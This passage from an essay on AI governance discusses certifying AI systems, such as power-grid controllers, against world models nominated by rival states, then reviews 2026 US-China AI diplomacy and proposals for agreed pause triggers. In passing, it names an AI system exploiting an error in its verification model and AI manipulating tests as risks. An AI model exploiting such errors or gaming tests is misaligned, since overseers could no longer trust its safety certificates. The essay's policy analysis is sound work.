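At least one of the nominated models also has to be completely sound. The power line in the earlier example has a normal limit of 100 MW and currently carries 70 MW. A's model includes hot weather, which can lower the limit to 90 MW, and a rise in demand of up to 10 MW. B's model omits the heat but includes a rise in demand of up to 20 MW. If an AI system proposes to add 8 MW, the flow reaches at most 88 MW in A's model, where the limit is at least 90, and at most 98 MW in B's, where the limit is 100. The proposal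 is safe in both models, but on a hot day when demand rises by 20 MW, the line would carry 98 MW when its limit could be as low as 90.

Merging the two models would catch this. The merged model has a limit of 90 MW and a demand increase of up to 20 MW, so it allows no extra power. Merging also helps when conditions change over time. If inertia is 5.5 seconds in the morning and 2.5 in the evening, neither state's model allows both values, so two separate proofs do not cover the whole day. A single proof covers it if inertia can take any value from 2 to 6 seconds at every step. Merged models therefore protect against more kinds of error, but they also block more actions.

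### Blocking a rival with an extreme model

The main political weakness of this arrangement is that either state can block the other's AI systems by nominating an absurdly cautious model. If B insists that inertia might fall to 0.1 seconds, probably no system will pass.

One defence is to apply every nominated model to both states' systems, so that B blocks its own controllers as well. This works if both states have about as much to lose, but a state that is behind in AI might be happy to block both states' systems.

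The states could also require evidence for each range, such as measurements or a known mechanism. They would then again need an arbiter they both accept, this time to judge the evidence. That job would be easier than choosing the correct model, because the arbiter would only have to reject unsupported claims. On a grid full of heavy generators, it could easily reject a claim that inertia is 0.1 seconds, but a claim of 1.5 seconds would be harder to judge.

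Another option is to limit how often each state can block a system without giving a reason. This would still let a state block systems over dangers it can't explain without revealing secrets, while discouraging obstruction. But a state that had used up its vetoes would be unable to block a system if it then found a real danger it could not disclose.

| | One shared model | Every model either state nominates |
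|---|---|---|
| When the proof holds in reality | The shared model is sound | At least one nominated model is sound |
| Effect of an error in one model | It can affect certified systems everywhere | The other model may still catch it |
| What the states must agree on | The whole model | The specification, and limits on nominations |
| How a state can obstruct | By refusing to adopt or update the model | By nominating an extreme model |

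A single model is cheaper, and engineers in both countries would learn to use it well. But an AI system that finds an error in it could exploit that error wherever the model applies. With two models, a dangerous plan has to pass in both, although the models may share some of the same flaws.

Nominated models look like the better choice for rivals, at least where a tight enough bound exists, because each state relies mainly on its own experts, which is closer to how governments behave. They are least suitable where the states' models barely overlap, as might happen with forecasts of economic growth, because very little would then be provably safe in both models.

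### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

Scientists have come closer to proposing such a scheme than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, who agreed on a set of recommendations in Venice in 2024. Gardels reproduces them in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The participants included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

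The Venice statement calls testing insufficient for advanced systems. It asks developers for a "high-confidence safety case", a documented argument that the design has a low probability of causing harm. Checks during operation would verify that the argument's assumptions still hold and safely shut the system down if it left its intended environment. States would work towards recognising each other's frameworks, an international body would set standards, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. The statement also calls for research into how states could verify each other's claims without exposing private information.

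A guaranteed-safe certificate could form part of such a safety case. But the statement does not require a formal proof or a shared world model, and mutual recognition of frameworks would let each state use its own. The group met again in July 2025, in Shanghai, and repeated its call for international cooperation, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities. Its first version reflected the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, has one section on specification and validation and another on verification. States would find it much easier to agree that these problems deserve research than to be bound by the results.

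Governments have concentrated on talking to each other. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before that summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

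Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This rule concerns who makes decisions, and stating it does not require a model of a battlefield.

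Before one international AI meeting in the summer of 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed international certification of AI systems against formal world models. An exchange of testing methods could be a first step, because officials would learn how the other side judges evidence. The incident channel could also help a future scheme, which would need a fast way to report errors in a model.

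### Agreeing on when to stop

An alternative approach is to limit how capable AI systems may become, or to pause development when danger signs appear. Shlomit Wagman, a former Israeli regulator who chaired the risk group of the international body against money laundering, argues for this approach in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman (2026) thinks the United States and China are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship, military use or the values AI should serve. But neither benefits from losing control of an AI system, so she proposes that they agree on warning signs and on which development steps must slow down or stop when those signs appear.

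Her possible signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Inspectors could check some of these without a model of power grids or human cells. To limit computing power, the two sides have to agree on how to count operations, but not on everything an AI system might do to the world.

Rival states that agreed to limit computing for AI would still need to share the belief that systems below the limit are reasonably safe. This belief is much vaguer than a world model, which makes it easier to accept but harder to test. It could also become outdated, because better algorithms can make the same amount of computing more dangerous from one year to the next. A limit also provides no way to use the systems above it, whereas a certificate could let a powerful system run a power grid while other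 uses remained forbidden.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating risky and expensive enough that states prefer to comply. Certification would need similar monitoring because a certificate covers only the AI system it names. A state could present a valid certificate for its grid controller while secretly running an uncertified system elsewhere.
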